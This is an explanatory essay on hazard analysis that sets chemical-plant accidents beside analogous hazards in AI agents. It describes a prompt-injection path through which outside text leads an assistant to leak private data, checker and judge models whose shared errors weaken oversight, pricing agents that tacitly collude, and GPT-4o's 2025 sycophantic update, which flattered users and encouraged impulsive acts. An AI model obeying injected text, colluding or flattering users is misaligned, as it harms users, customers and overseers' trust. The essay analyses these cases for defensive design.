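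On 18 February 2015, an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, involved such a heat exchanger. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, published its investigation report, *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion*, in 2017.

The unit broke heavy oil into lighter products using a powdered catalyst. Hydrocarbons passed from a reactor to a distillation column. The used catalyst went through a valve to a regenerator, where air burned off its deposits. The exhaust gas went to an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates and produces sparks in normal use.

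Two days before the explosion, a machine in the exhaust system vibrated so much that the unit automatically went into standby. Two barriers were then supposed to keep hydrocarbons away from the air and the sparks: a layer of catalyst on top of the closed valve, and steam to keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the column. Both barriers failed, and the explosion depended on conditions in four parts of the unit.

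| Part of the unit | Condition on 18 February | Why it seemed tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst valve | Erosion had left a gap of about 16 square inches, and the catalyst drained away | Steam could still hold the hydrocarbons back |
| Steam supply | Operators had cut the main flow from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour | The written procedure allowed as little as 2,000 |
| Distillation column | A leaking heat exchanger had raised the pressure to about 8.5 pounds per square inch | The company expected only a minor financial loss from such a leak |
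| Precipitator | It was still switched on | The refinery designed it to stay on during standby |

The operators reduced the steam because it was escaping from an opening where maintenance workers needed to install a metal plate. Hydrocarbons then flowed back from the column into the reactor, through the worn valve and on to the precipitator. Staff noticed gas alarms and increased the steam again, but it was too late.

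A similar repair in 2012 shows that the low steam flow was dangerous only in combination with other conditions. Operators that year reduced the steam to roughly 6,500 pounds an hour, less than in 2015, and no hydrocarbons escaped. The catalyst layer was intact, and the column pressure was about half what it was in 2015. ExxonMobil reused the 2012 procedure without checking whether those conditions still held, and CSB found that nobody had ever calculated how much steam was necessary.

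The worn valve was a hidden fault when the unit went into standby. The refinery tested the valve every four years by partly closing it, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal. The valve and the heat exchanger were also not entirely independent, because the refinery had postponed work on both until the same maintenance shutdown in June 2015. The double jeopardy rule would therefore not have justified leaving out this combination.

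Company reviews had identified valve erosion and exchanger leaks as possible, but listed only a financial consequence for each. A 2006 hazard analysis had also found that flammable vapour could reach the precipitator. ExxonMobil responded by installing carbon monoxide detectors, because it expected any hydrocarbons to burn partly in the regenerator and produce that gas. During standby, the regenerator was too cool for this to happen, and further analyses in 2009 and 2014 did not cover the possibility.

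The CSB writes that typical hazard analyses could have difficulty identifying the rise in column pressure. It argues that the refinery should have measured the pressure difference between the reactor and the column, and shut the unit down when the difference became too small. Like a trip that compares the flows of A and B, this shutdown would have worked even if nobody had predicted the heat exchanger leak. However, engineers can only design such a trip if they know which relation must hold to keep the plant safe.

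Inadequate hazard analysis was only part of the problem. By the morning of the explosion, managers knew that the valve was leaking, and one of them wrote a note asking whether this made the procedure invalid, but they continued with the repair. Four contractors needed first aid after fleeing, and a large piece of debris landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for over a year, which CSB (2017) estimated cost California's drivers $2.4 billion.

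### Combined deviations in an AI agent

Suppose the employee asks the company assistant to send a delivery schedule to a colleague, Anna Novak. The file search returns a salary list as well as the schedule, and the model attaches both. This is harmless because the colleague works in human resources and already has access to the list. On another day, the model attaches only the schedule, but the mail sender addresses the email to a customer who is also called Anna Novak, which is a minor embarrassment. If both deviations happen together, the customer receives the salary list.

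A check on either node alone could miss this, because the employee is allowed to open the list and the customer is a legitimate recipient. The software would have to check whether this recipient may see these files, which is again a check on the relation between two nodes.

Many developers would add a second model to review each mail before it goes out. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) notes that using one model to evaluate another is becoming more common. The second model is a valuable safeguard if the two make different mistakes, but it adds less protection if they tend to make the same ones, just as a second pump adds less protection if it shares the first pump's power supply.

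Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Agreement on correct answers does not count towards this measure.

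On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

Shared errors can greatly weaken a checker. Suppose one model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong, and a checker answers the same questions and flags any disagreement. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the first model, it will be wrong on about 10 of those 100. It will miss about 3 errors because it happens to choose the same wrong option. But difficult questions tend to be difficult for both models. If the checker is wrong on 50 of the 100 and chooses the same wrong option on 60% of those 50, it will miss 30 errors. The 50 is an assumption, and the 60% is the Helm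 average.

Using a checker from a different company only partly reduces shared errors. In the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same underlying architecture about 8 points more often. Models that shared neither still agreed on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures.

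Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers as the standard for marking another's. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judging model, because shared mistakes counted as correct. The inflation was often largest for models from the judging model's own company.

But random choice is probably too low a baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. They also used multiple-choice questions and résumé ratings, which are simpler than an agent's work. The models they name date from 2024 or earlier.

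Judges on a panel of AI models can also make the same errors, which makes the panel worth fewer independent judges than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. It found a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

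*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) obtained a value of 3.5 for a panel of ten open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. A unanimous vote from such a panel is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions.

A language model is also a shared service, since the main model, the sub-agent and the checker may all depend on the same provider. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the resulting hazard "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* points out that a provider may change the model without its customers noticing, and recommends checking related models when a weakness is found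 in one. A HAZOP of the assistant could treat the model provider as a global node and consider outages and updates there.

A more independent safeguard would use a different source of information, such as the official duty rate in the previous section's example, or a different kind of test. For the salary list, a fixed rule could block confidential attachments to outside addresses. Such checks also make errors, but those errors are less likely to coincide with the model's. The checks are also narrow. For example, a rule about attachments would not stop the model from copying the salaries into the body of the email.

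Regular tests can reveal a checker that has silently stopped working. If the company sends a message with a known error through the checker every day, a complete failure stays hidden for half a day on average, compared with half a year under a yearly test. People must also compare a sample of approved messages with reliable answers, because agreement between the models cannot reveal mistakes they share.

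## Unsafe interactions in which no part deviates

A combined deviation needs at least two departures from design intent. In the kind of hazard covered here, there are none.

In the HAZOP standard's reactor, material A must flow in faster than material B. Suppose the designer gives each line its own range: 105 to 135 litres a minute for A, and 85 to 110 for B. If A runs at 106 and B at 109, both lines are within range, but B exceeds A and the reactor could explode. LESS flow of A means under 105 and MORE flow of B means over 110, so neither guideword applies. The mistake is that the ranges overlap between 105 and 110. Raising A's lower limit to 115 would remove the overlap.

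Most conflicts are harder to see than two overlapping ranges. In a real plant, a valve may be closed for a good reason at one node while another node needs it open.

### The Shell Moerdijk explosion

On 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, and injured two people. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reconstructs the events from the Dutch Safety Board's report in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*. CAST is her method for finding out why the controls on a system, including its managers and regulators, did not prevent an accident.

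The unit had two reactors filled with catalyst pellets. Separation vessels split what came out of the reactors into liquid and gas, and the gas finally went to a flare. Every three or four years, staff replaced the pellets and restarted the unit. One step of the restart was to warm the reactors with circulating ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, while a flow of nitrogen helped to spread it over the pellets. The accident happened during this step:

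1. The operator began to heat the ethylbenzene shortly before 21:00. Its flow to the second reactor became unstable, which left some pellets dry.
2. The ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the pellets and produced heat. Liquid carried the heat away from the wet pellets, but the dry zones became very hot.
3. The heat started another reaction, with copper oxide in the pellets, which released gas. The reactions reinforced each other and ran out of control.
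4. At 22:16, the liquid in the second separation vessel was above its limit, and an automatic trip closed the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare.
5. The gas could no longer escape to the flare. The rising pressure also stopped the flow of nitrogen, which the pellets needed to stay wet.
6. At about 22:47, the pressure began to climb from 7 bar to at least 93 bar within two minutes, too fast for the relief valves. The reactor burst, and a separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later.

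Debris from the Moerdijk explosion landed up to 800 metres away. *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (NL Times, 2019) reports that a court ruled Shell had not taken sufficient measures to prevent such an incident.

The trip was meant to prevent an accident like the one at Milford Haven. But the same discharge also had to let gas out, and the two requirements conflict in one situation.

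| Liquid in the separation vessel | Gas forming in the reactor | What the discharge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Little | Stay open |
| Too high | Little | Close, to protect the flare |
| Normal | Much | Stay open, to release the gas |
| Too high | Much | Close to protect the flare, and stay open to release the gas |

On the night of the accident, the unit was in the situation shown in the last row. A single valve has no safe setting in that situation, so the designers would have needed another route for the gas or a way to prevent the reaction.

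### What worked and what did not

Leveson writes that no physical control failed before the reactor and the vessel collapsed. This is true of the equipment, but other things deviated that night.

| Item | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| High-level trip | It closed the discharge when the liquid was too high | Worked as designed, but the design trapped the gas |
| Relief valves | They could not release the gas fast enough | Design flaw: the designers sized them for a different event, a pressure build-up from the hydrogen system |
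| Temperature sensors | They missed the hot zones | Design flaw: there were too few |
| Nitrogen flow | It was below the 475 kg an hour that the designers had calculated | Deviation from the design, but the work instructions gave no figure |
| Ethylbenzene flow | It dropped almost to zero twice in the last hour | Deviation |
| Heating | The design rate was 30°C an hour; staff agreed on 50°C and then exceeded it | Deviation, partly because the instructions left out the design rate |
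| Gas discharge | It stayed closed for the last 32 minutes | Disputed |

The last row is uncertain because the accounts differ. *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023) lists the operator's failure to reset the discharge as a critical factor and the trip's effect on venting as a design fault. Leveson adds that an automatic reset followed an earlier high-level alarm but not the last one, and that the Safety Board could not explain why.

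A HAZOP team could have found the deviations in the table with LESS flow and MORE heat, and the effect of the trip by applying NO to the gas discharge. It would have struggled to fill in the consequences column correctly, because everyone at Shell believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' association, this belief came from a 1977 test at 130°C with the catalyst then in use. Shell later changed the catalyst but did not include its combination with ethylbenzene in the test programme for runaway reactions, because the liquid was supposedly inert, according to KIVI's summary of a talk by one of Shell's safety engineers. A team that shared the belief would have seen no source of gas during heating, and therefore little harm in a closed discharge.

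Shell never did a safety study focused on the heating step. A 1997 review covered failures during production and during the final step of the restart, when hydrogen prepares the catalyst, but not during the heating in between. The accident is therefore weak evidence about what a HAZOP would have missed.

Shell had a warning in 2010, when a reactor of the same design overheated during the same step at a Shell plant in Nanhai, China, also with the gas discharge closed. Staff there opened the discharge in time. Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak, and the company did not reconsider whether ethylbenzene was safe.

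### Are such accidents becoming more common?

Leveson wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that interactions among components that all work as designed are "increasing in number and importance" as causes of losses. She attributes this to software, which lets engineers build systems with more connections than they can predict. Software also usually does what its developers specified, even when the specification is unsafe, and rarely breaks down the way a pump does.

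The explanation is plausible, but Leveson gives no counts. She also has a stake in the claim, because she developed the theory behind STPA, the main alternative to HAZOP for such hazards.

*Fifteen years of incident analysis* (Kooi, Manuel and Mud, 2020), a Dutch study, offers a partial test. It examined 326 incidents with hazardous substances at major chemical companies between 2004 and 2018, and found that the immediate and underlying causes remained substantially unchanged. Human error and material degradation were the immediate causes of 56% of the incidents. In 48%, a deviation went unnoticed because the company lacked suitable instruments or procedures to detect it.

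These figures suggest that ordinary deviations still cause most chemical accidents. They are evidence against a large shift in the Dutch chemical industry up to 2018, but a small one could have gone undetected. Kooi and colleagues classified each incident by which of 41 safety measures had failed, which makes it hard to count accidents caused by a measure that worked. For instance, an analyst could record the Moerdijk trip as an unsuitable safeguard, and the statistics would then omit the conflict between the two requirements. The study also provides little evidence about aircraft, cars or other systems that depend more heavily on software.

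### Would larger nodes solve the problem?

A defender of HAZOP could object that the reactor pressure did deviate at Moerdijk. If the team treats the whole unit as one node whose design intent includes letting gas out as fast as it forms, MORE pressure is an ordinary deviation and the trip is one of its causes. The same applies to the overlapping ranges for A and B, since a node that contains both lines can have "A flows faster than B" as its intent.

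This is true by definition. Nobody intends an explosion, so every accident deviates from the intent of some sufficiently large node.

Larger nodes also have a practical benefit. With a larger node at Moerdijk, the team would have discussed the trip, the separation vessel and the flare together, and somebody would have been more likely to notice the conflict. Primatech says some companies combine lines and major vessels into "super nodes", which give a broader view and speed up the study. It warns that they also complicate the analysis and that teams may miss scenarios.

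Merging nodes leaves the team with fewer prompts. As a rough example, six nodes with four elements each and eleven guidewords have 6 × 4 × 11 = 264 matrix cells, while one merged node with eight elements has 8 × 11 = 88. "LESS flow" then covers every line in the merged node, so the team has to remember each line without a separate row as a prompt. If the whole plant is one node, "MORE pressure" is little more specific than "explosion" at the top of an empty fault tree.

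Primatech expects different ways of dividing a process into nodes to give equivalent results, but acknowledges that nobody has proven this empirically. Equivalence seems unlikely for very large nodes, since Primatech also warns that they can lead to missed scenarios. A larger node also would not have corrected the belief that ethylbenzene was inert.

Keeping the small nodes and adding a second pass over the automatic actions would take less work. For each trip, the team asks what else depends on the valve it closes or the pump it stops. A plant has far fewer trips than pairs of nodes, so this is manageable. The second pass would find the conflict at Moerdijk but not the overlapping ranges, which involve no automatic action.

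### Three legitimate permissions

The company assistant can search private files, read text from outside the company and send mail. It needs all three when the employee asks it to confirm a delivery date with a supplier. A team that studies each node separately would have no reason to object to any of these permissions.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might control, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Together, these allow private data to leave the company. The supplier's message enters the same context window as the employee's request, and the model cannot reliably separate text it should obey from text it should only read. An outsider may therefore be able to influence what the model does with the employee's files.

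Removing any one permission breaks the path, but each removal has a cost.

| Permission removed | Why the path breaks | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private data | The model has nothing confidential to disclose | It cannot look up the order |
| Reading outside text | An outsider cannot influence the model | It cannot read the supplier's message |
| Sending data outside | The data has no way out | She has to send the reply herself |

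The three permissions do not match the nodes one to one. Her mailbox contains both private data and text from outsiders, so the mail reader alone supplies two of the three. The web-research sub-agent sends its search queries to another company, so data could still leave if the mail sender were disabled.

Whether any node deviates here is debatable. The file search returns a file she may open, and the mail sender sends a message to the address it is given, so both tools keep to their design intent. The language model deviates if its design intent is to choose steps that serve her request. A HAZOP team could find this deviation by applying the guide word OTHER THAN to the model, but would then have to work out which permissions make it serious. The assistant's eight nodes form 56 groups of three, and the worksheet has no row for any of them.

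Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls the combination "a nasty security hole" whenever it occurs. The warning gives no estimate of how often a company should expect the hole to be exploited. It is still useful, because a designer can easily inspect permissions but not a model's susceptibility to outside text. The simplest rule is to allow at most two of the three in any session unless a person approves the third, though this would interrupt one of this assistant's most ordinary tasks.

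### Information-flow labels

Information-flow labels allow a finer check. The software around the model labels each piece of data with the people who may read it. When the model uses several pieces to write something new, the software labels the result with only the people who may read all of them. Before any mail goes out, the software checks that the mail's label includes the recipient.

The previous section described an email that could have sent a salary list to a customer called Anna Novak instead of a colleague of the same name. With labels, the check works like this:

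| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Delivery schedule | The employee, Anna Novak (colleague), Anna Novak (customer) |
| Salary list | The employee, Anna Novak (colleague) |
| Email written from both | The employee, Anna Novak (colleague) |

The customer is not in the last set, so the software blocks the email to her. It would allow the same email to the colleague. The check does not depend on the model's judgement or on where the salaries appear, so it also covers the body of the email, which a rule about attachments would not.

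The software blocks harmless messages too. If the order document is for staff only, a reply based on it is also for staff only, so the assistant cannot send the supplier the delivery date. The software cannot detect whether the model used one date or the whole order. In a simple version, everything the model writes after opening the document, even a message about something else, has the same restriction until the model starts again with an empty context window.

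The software could require fewer approvals if it tracked where text comes from as well as who may read it. It would ask for approval only when the window contains both restricted data and outside text, and the recipient is an outsider. If the employee asks for a new message to the supplier, and the window holds only her request and the order, the message goes out without delay. But this gives up some protection, because the model may include the wrong part of the order by mistake. Replies to outsiders would still need approval whenever they use restricted data, and an employee who receives 20 such requests a day may soon approve them without reading them.

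A separate program could instead extract the delivery date and give that field its own label. This removes the need for approval, but somebody has to decide in advance which fields may leave the company.

### Permitted facts that reveal a secret

Labels can also fail when every label is correct. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) classify risks that arise when language models exchange text, in groups of two to five up to whole networks. Some of their categories involve a model that misbehaves, for example by deceiving its evaluators, but others do not require misbehaviour. Under "data leakage", they note that restricted information can escape even if each model enforces its access rules, because someone can reconstruct it from the models' combined outputs.

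The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the mechanism involves only arithmetic. For example, the company might let an outside consultant see a team's total pay but not individual salaries. In March, the assistant tells him that the team's five members earn a total of €300,000 a year. In April, after one person joins, it tells him that the six members earn €372,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, the new member earns the difference, €72,000.

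Both totals are labelled as information the consultant may have, so he can read them separately and together. Every node has followed its rule, but he has learned a salary that the company meant to keep private. To prevent this, someone must notice that two permitted totals can reveal a private salary, and then restrict totals for groups that differ by one person.

### Agents that set prices

Agents that together produce a harmful result may also belong to different companies. Bisconti and colleagues call it "miscoordination" when each agent pursues its assigned goal sensibly but the combined result is harmful. They list "collusion" as a separate risk, in which agents coordinate to their shared advantage, with or without an explicit incentive to cooperate.

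Pricing shows how both can happen. Two shops compete for 100 customers a day. They sell the same product, which costs them €5 a unit. Customers choose the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop has an agent instructed to maximise long-term profit.

| Prices | Daily profit of the first shop |
|---|---|
| Both charge €10 | 50 × €5 = €250 |
| The first shop charges €9, the second €10 | 100 × €4 = €400 |
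| Both charge €9 | 50 × €4 = €200 |

Cutting the price to €9 earns the first shop an extra €150 on the first day. If the second agent matches the cut the next day, the first shop earns €50 a day less than it did at €10, which cancels the gain after three days. An agent that expects its rival to respond therefore has a good reason to leave the price at €10. Neither agent has disobeyed its instruction or sent the other a message, but the customers pay €400 a day more than they would if competition brought the price down to €6.

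There is some experimental support for this. Bisconti and colleagues cite simulated markets as evidence that agents which are each well aligned can settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to. The simulations come from *Algorithmic collusion by large language models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) and later work by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Bisconti and colleagues do not report how large the effect was or how often it occurred. The 2024 experiments also used models that companies have since replaced, and real markets have more sellers and less predictable customers, which should make high prices harder to sustain.

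Telling each agent not to collude may not help, because an agent can keep its price high without any agreement. A check on one agent would show a lawful price and a healthy profit. Only someone who can compare both prices with the product's cost, such as a competition authority or the operator of an online marketplace, can see the harm. Neither shop's HAZOP team would normally have the other shop's agent on its drawings.

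## Feedback loops between nodes, memory and users

In a feedback loop, an effect returns to where it began. A HAZOP team may correctly record each link in the loop as an ordinary knock-on effect, but the danger depends on how much of a disturbance returns after one trip round the loop, which a node-by-node worksheet has no column for.

### A reactor that heats its own feed

Many chemical reactions release heat. To save fuel, engineers often use the reactor's hot outlet stream to warm the cold feed in a heat exchanger. Suppose each extra degree at the outlet adds 0.6 degrees to the feed, and each extra degree in the feed adds 1.5 degrees at the outlet.

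A HAZOP team that treats the exchanger and the reactor as separate nodes would apply the guide word MORE to the temperature in each. It would record that a hotter outlet stream warms the feed, and that a warmer feed heats the outlet. Both entries are correct and neither looks alarming. But if something heats the outlet by 5 degrees, the feed warms by 3 degrees, which adds another 4.5 degrees at the outlet, and that increase warms the feed again.

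| Trips round the loop | Added at the outlet on this trip | Total rise at the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 34.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 44.5 |
| No further change | 0 | 50.0 |

The fraction that returns after one trip around the loop is the loop gain, here 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. For a disturbance *d* and a loop gain *g* between 0 and 1, the total is *d* + *dg* + *dg*² + ... = *d* / (1 − *g*), which here is 5 / 0.1 = 50 degrees. At a gain of 1, every trip adds another 5 degrees and the temperature never settles, and above 1, each addition is larger than the last.

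When the gain is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the total. If cleaning the exchanger increases what it passes on from 0.6 degrees to 0.65, the gain rises to 0.975 and the same disturbance settles at 200 degrees. If the exchanger passes on 0.67 degrees, the gain exceeds 1 and the temperature runs away. An engineer who reviewed the exchanger alone would see only that it had become slightly more efficient.

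Other loops shrink a disturbance because its effect returns with the opposite sign. In a thermostat, for example, a rise in temperature reduces the heating. A signed directed graph can show which type a loop is, but not its gain.

The formula also assumes linearity, meaning that each degree has the same effect however hot the reactor already is. This is roughly true for small changes. In a large excursion, the reaction eventually uses up its raw material and the temperature levels off, though the heat may damage the equipment first. Baldan (2024), in *Control of a feed-effluent heat exchanger/reactor system*, says these exchangers are common in the chemical industry and warns that their non-linear behaviour can lead to instability, large temperature rises or a reaction that dies out. Designers can calculate in advance how much heat an exchanger can recover before the system becomes unstable.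 Chen and Yu, in *Design and Control of Heat-Integrated Reactors*, call this limit the "ultimate effectiveness".

### An ammonia reactor that oscillated

A low gain does not guarantee stability either. In 1989, the pressure in a German ammonia reactor suddenly dropped, and the reactor's temperature began to swing between about 300°C and 500°C every six minutes. The swings lasted about two hours, until the pressure recovered. Such swings damage the catalyst, and after the incident they occurred more often and after smaller disturbances.

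In *Analysis of Instability in an Industrial Ammonia Reactor*, Morud and Skogestad traced the instability to the exchanger that preheated the feed. In their model, the exchanger passed on 0.629 degrees for each degree of change at the outlet, and the reactor passed on 0.218 for each degree of change in the feed. The loop gain was therefore only 0.137, and the formula predicts that a 5-degree disturbance would settle at less than 6 degrees.

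But those gains describe the temperatures only after they settle. When the feed becomes hotter, the reaction speeds up near the inlet and uses up material, so less reacts near the outlet and the temperature there drops at first. The outlet becomes hotter only after the heat has travelled through the catalyst, which takes almost six minutes. For a temperature swing that repeats about every seven minutes, the reactor's gain in the model was about 1.6, and the delay brought each swing back in step with the next. Since 1.6 × 0.629 is about 1, the swing could sustain itself.

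The model reactor was stable without the preheater, so a study of the reactor alone would not have found the oscillation. Morud and Skogestad propose a simple controller that adjusts the flow of cold gas mixed into the feed. If the controller reacts much faster than the reactor, the outlet has little influence on the feed temperature and the loop is effectively broken. This works until the cold-gas valve is fully closed and the controller can't reduce the flow any further.

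A HAZOP team can spot a feedback loop in a meeting by noticing when a consequence leads back to the deviation that caused it. The team cannot analyze the loop there, but it can ask a control engineer to calculate the gain and simulate the response over time.

### Memory as a loop

An AI agent with a memory can create a feedback loop by storing its own output and later treating it as past experience. Suppose the company assistant stores its quote, which uses an import duty of 2% instead of the correct 12%, in memory as a completed task. A month later it finds the record, uses 2% for another customer and stores that quote too. Two records now support the wrong rate, although both come from the same outdated web page.

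The memory stored and returned the text as designed. A HAZOP team could record "wrong fact stored" for the write step and "wrong fact returned" for the read step, but would still not know whether the error fades or spreads.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents. One answered questions about health records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Most experiments used the model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 or 180 example tasks and retrieved the most similar ones for each new task. The researchers compared four rules for storing new results.

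| Rule for storing results | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store only what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates over 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. Storing everything made two agents perform worse than if they had learned nothing, and hardly affected the third. When a new task resembled a past one, the agents tended to copy the past output, whether or not it was correct.

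Xiong and colleagues also ran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones, and it immediately did better. The gap between the two runs kept growing when the agent stored everything or relied on a language model's approval, as one would expect if errors return through memory. With the strictest rule, the gap gradually closed. That rule is hard to apply outside an experiment because it requires the correct answer to every task. A company could ask employees to check results, but they would miss some errors and have less time for other work.

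The model that approves new records is also part of the loop. A poor evaluator can delete good records and keep bad ones. When a strict evaluator was used to delete records that had led to poor results, the network agent's success rate rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model did the same job, the rate fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### Memories that the model rewrites

Many newer agents summarise their experience as general lessons and revise these as they work. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the revisions can make performance worse even when the experience is correct (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026). They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to summarise. Its accuracy on the same puzzles dropped to 52.6% by the tenth round when it revised its lessons after every puzzle, but stayed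 at 100% when it summarised all the solutions at once.

The fall from 100% somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it might not solve them all again. A repeat on 33 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. The model solved 58.5% of them on an average attempt without memory, and 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

More capable models had the same problem to differing degrees. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps, using four models.

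| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined, so a short test would have shown only the improvement. Even after declining, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than it had without memory.

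Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not end the loop. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent follows a faulty rule, stores a record of what it did, and later derives a new faulty rule from that record. If someone deletes the original rule, the record and the new rule remain. The researchers call this "error reproduction". Their remedy is to keep the records of past tasks, derive fresh guidance for each new task, and discard it afterwards.

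Discarding the guidance improved success in all four settings compared. In a simulated household, Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 26.7% to 54.7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's rose only from 92.7% to 96.0%. The loop still exists, because the stored records can contain actions that followed bad guidance. Zhang and colleagues also favour keeping the original records, but point out that these grow without limit, so an agent will eventually have to summarise them.

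Memory does not explain every failure that follows its introduction. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reported that broad and vague lessons did more damage to other tasks than specific ones.

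### The 2025 sycophancy episode

Users can also be part of a loop. They rate a model's answers, the developer trains the model on the ratings, and the new model's answers influence the next ratings. If users tend to prefer agreement, training can make the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please them at the expense of honesty or their interests.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

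OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including changes to how feedback, memory and recent data were used. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

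OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the separate changes.

| Test before release | What it covered | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | The results looked good, and no release test measured sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the other results |
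| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Sycophancy also affects users with no bad intentions |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like the model |

A whole-system test can therefore miss an interaction if nobody measures its harmful effect. The user trial was a particularly weak check because it measured approval, which the new training signal also rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

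The trial may also have been too short. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Memory could create another feedback loop if the model stores a user's opinions and agrees with them in later conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

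The episode is better evidence of a harmful combination than of a growing feedback loop. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report that sycophancy increased from one training round to the next. It withdrew the update within days, so sycophancy had little time to grow this way.

### Loops within a conversation

A shorter loop runs between the user and the chatbot during a conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) simulated conversations between chatbots and users with paranoid beliefs. If we read the study's coefficients as points on a common scale, then across 300 simulations a one-point rise in the chatbot's paranoia predicted a 0.374-point rise in the user's next message, and a one-point rise in the user's paranoia predicted a 0.450-point rise in the chatbot's.

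Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of 0.17, but this leaves out how long each party stays paranoid. Suppose each also carries over 60% of its own paranoia from one message to the next. By the earlier formula, every effect then adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times its initial size. The gain becomes (0.374 × 2.5) × (0.450 × 2.5), or about 1.05, which is above 1, so the beliefs escalate. At 50%, the gain would be only 0.67. The 60% and 50% are assumptions, but they show that the links between two nodes are not enough to calculate the gain if each node also affects itself.

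*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some evidence that feedback loops matter in real conversations. It analysed over 390,000 messages from 19 people's delusional conversations with chatbots. People had a strong but short-lived influence on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a longer-lasting influence on them. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, which is plausible because its earlier answers usually remain in the context window. The study cannot show how often ordinary users enter such a loop, since it looked at conversations that were already delusional.

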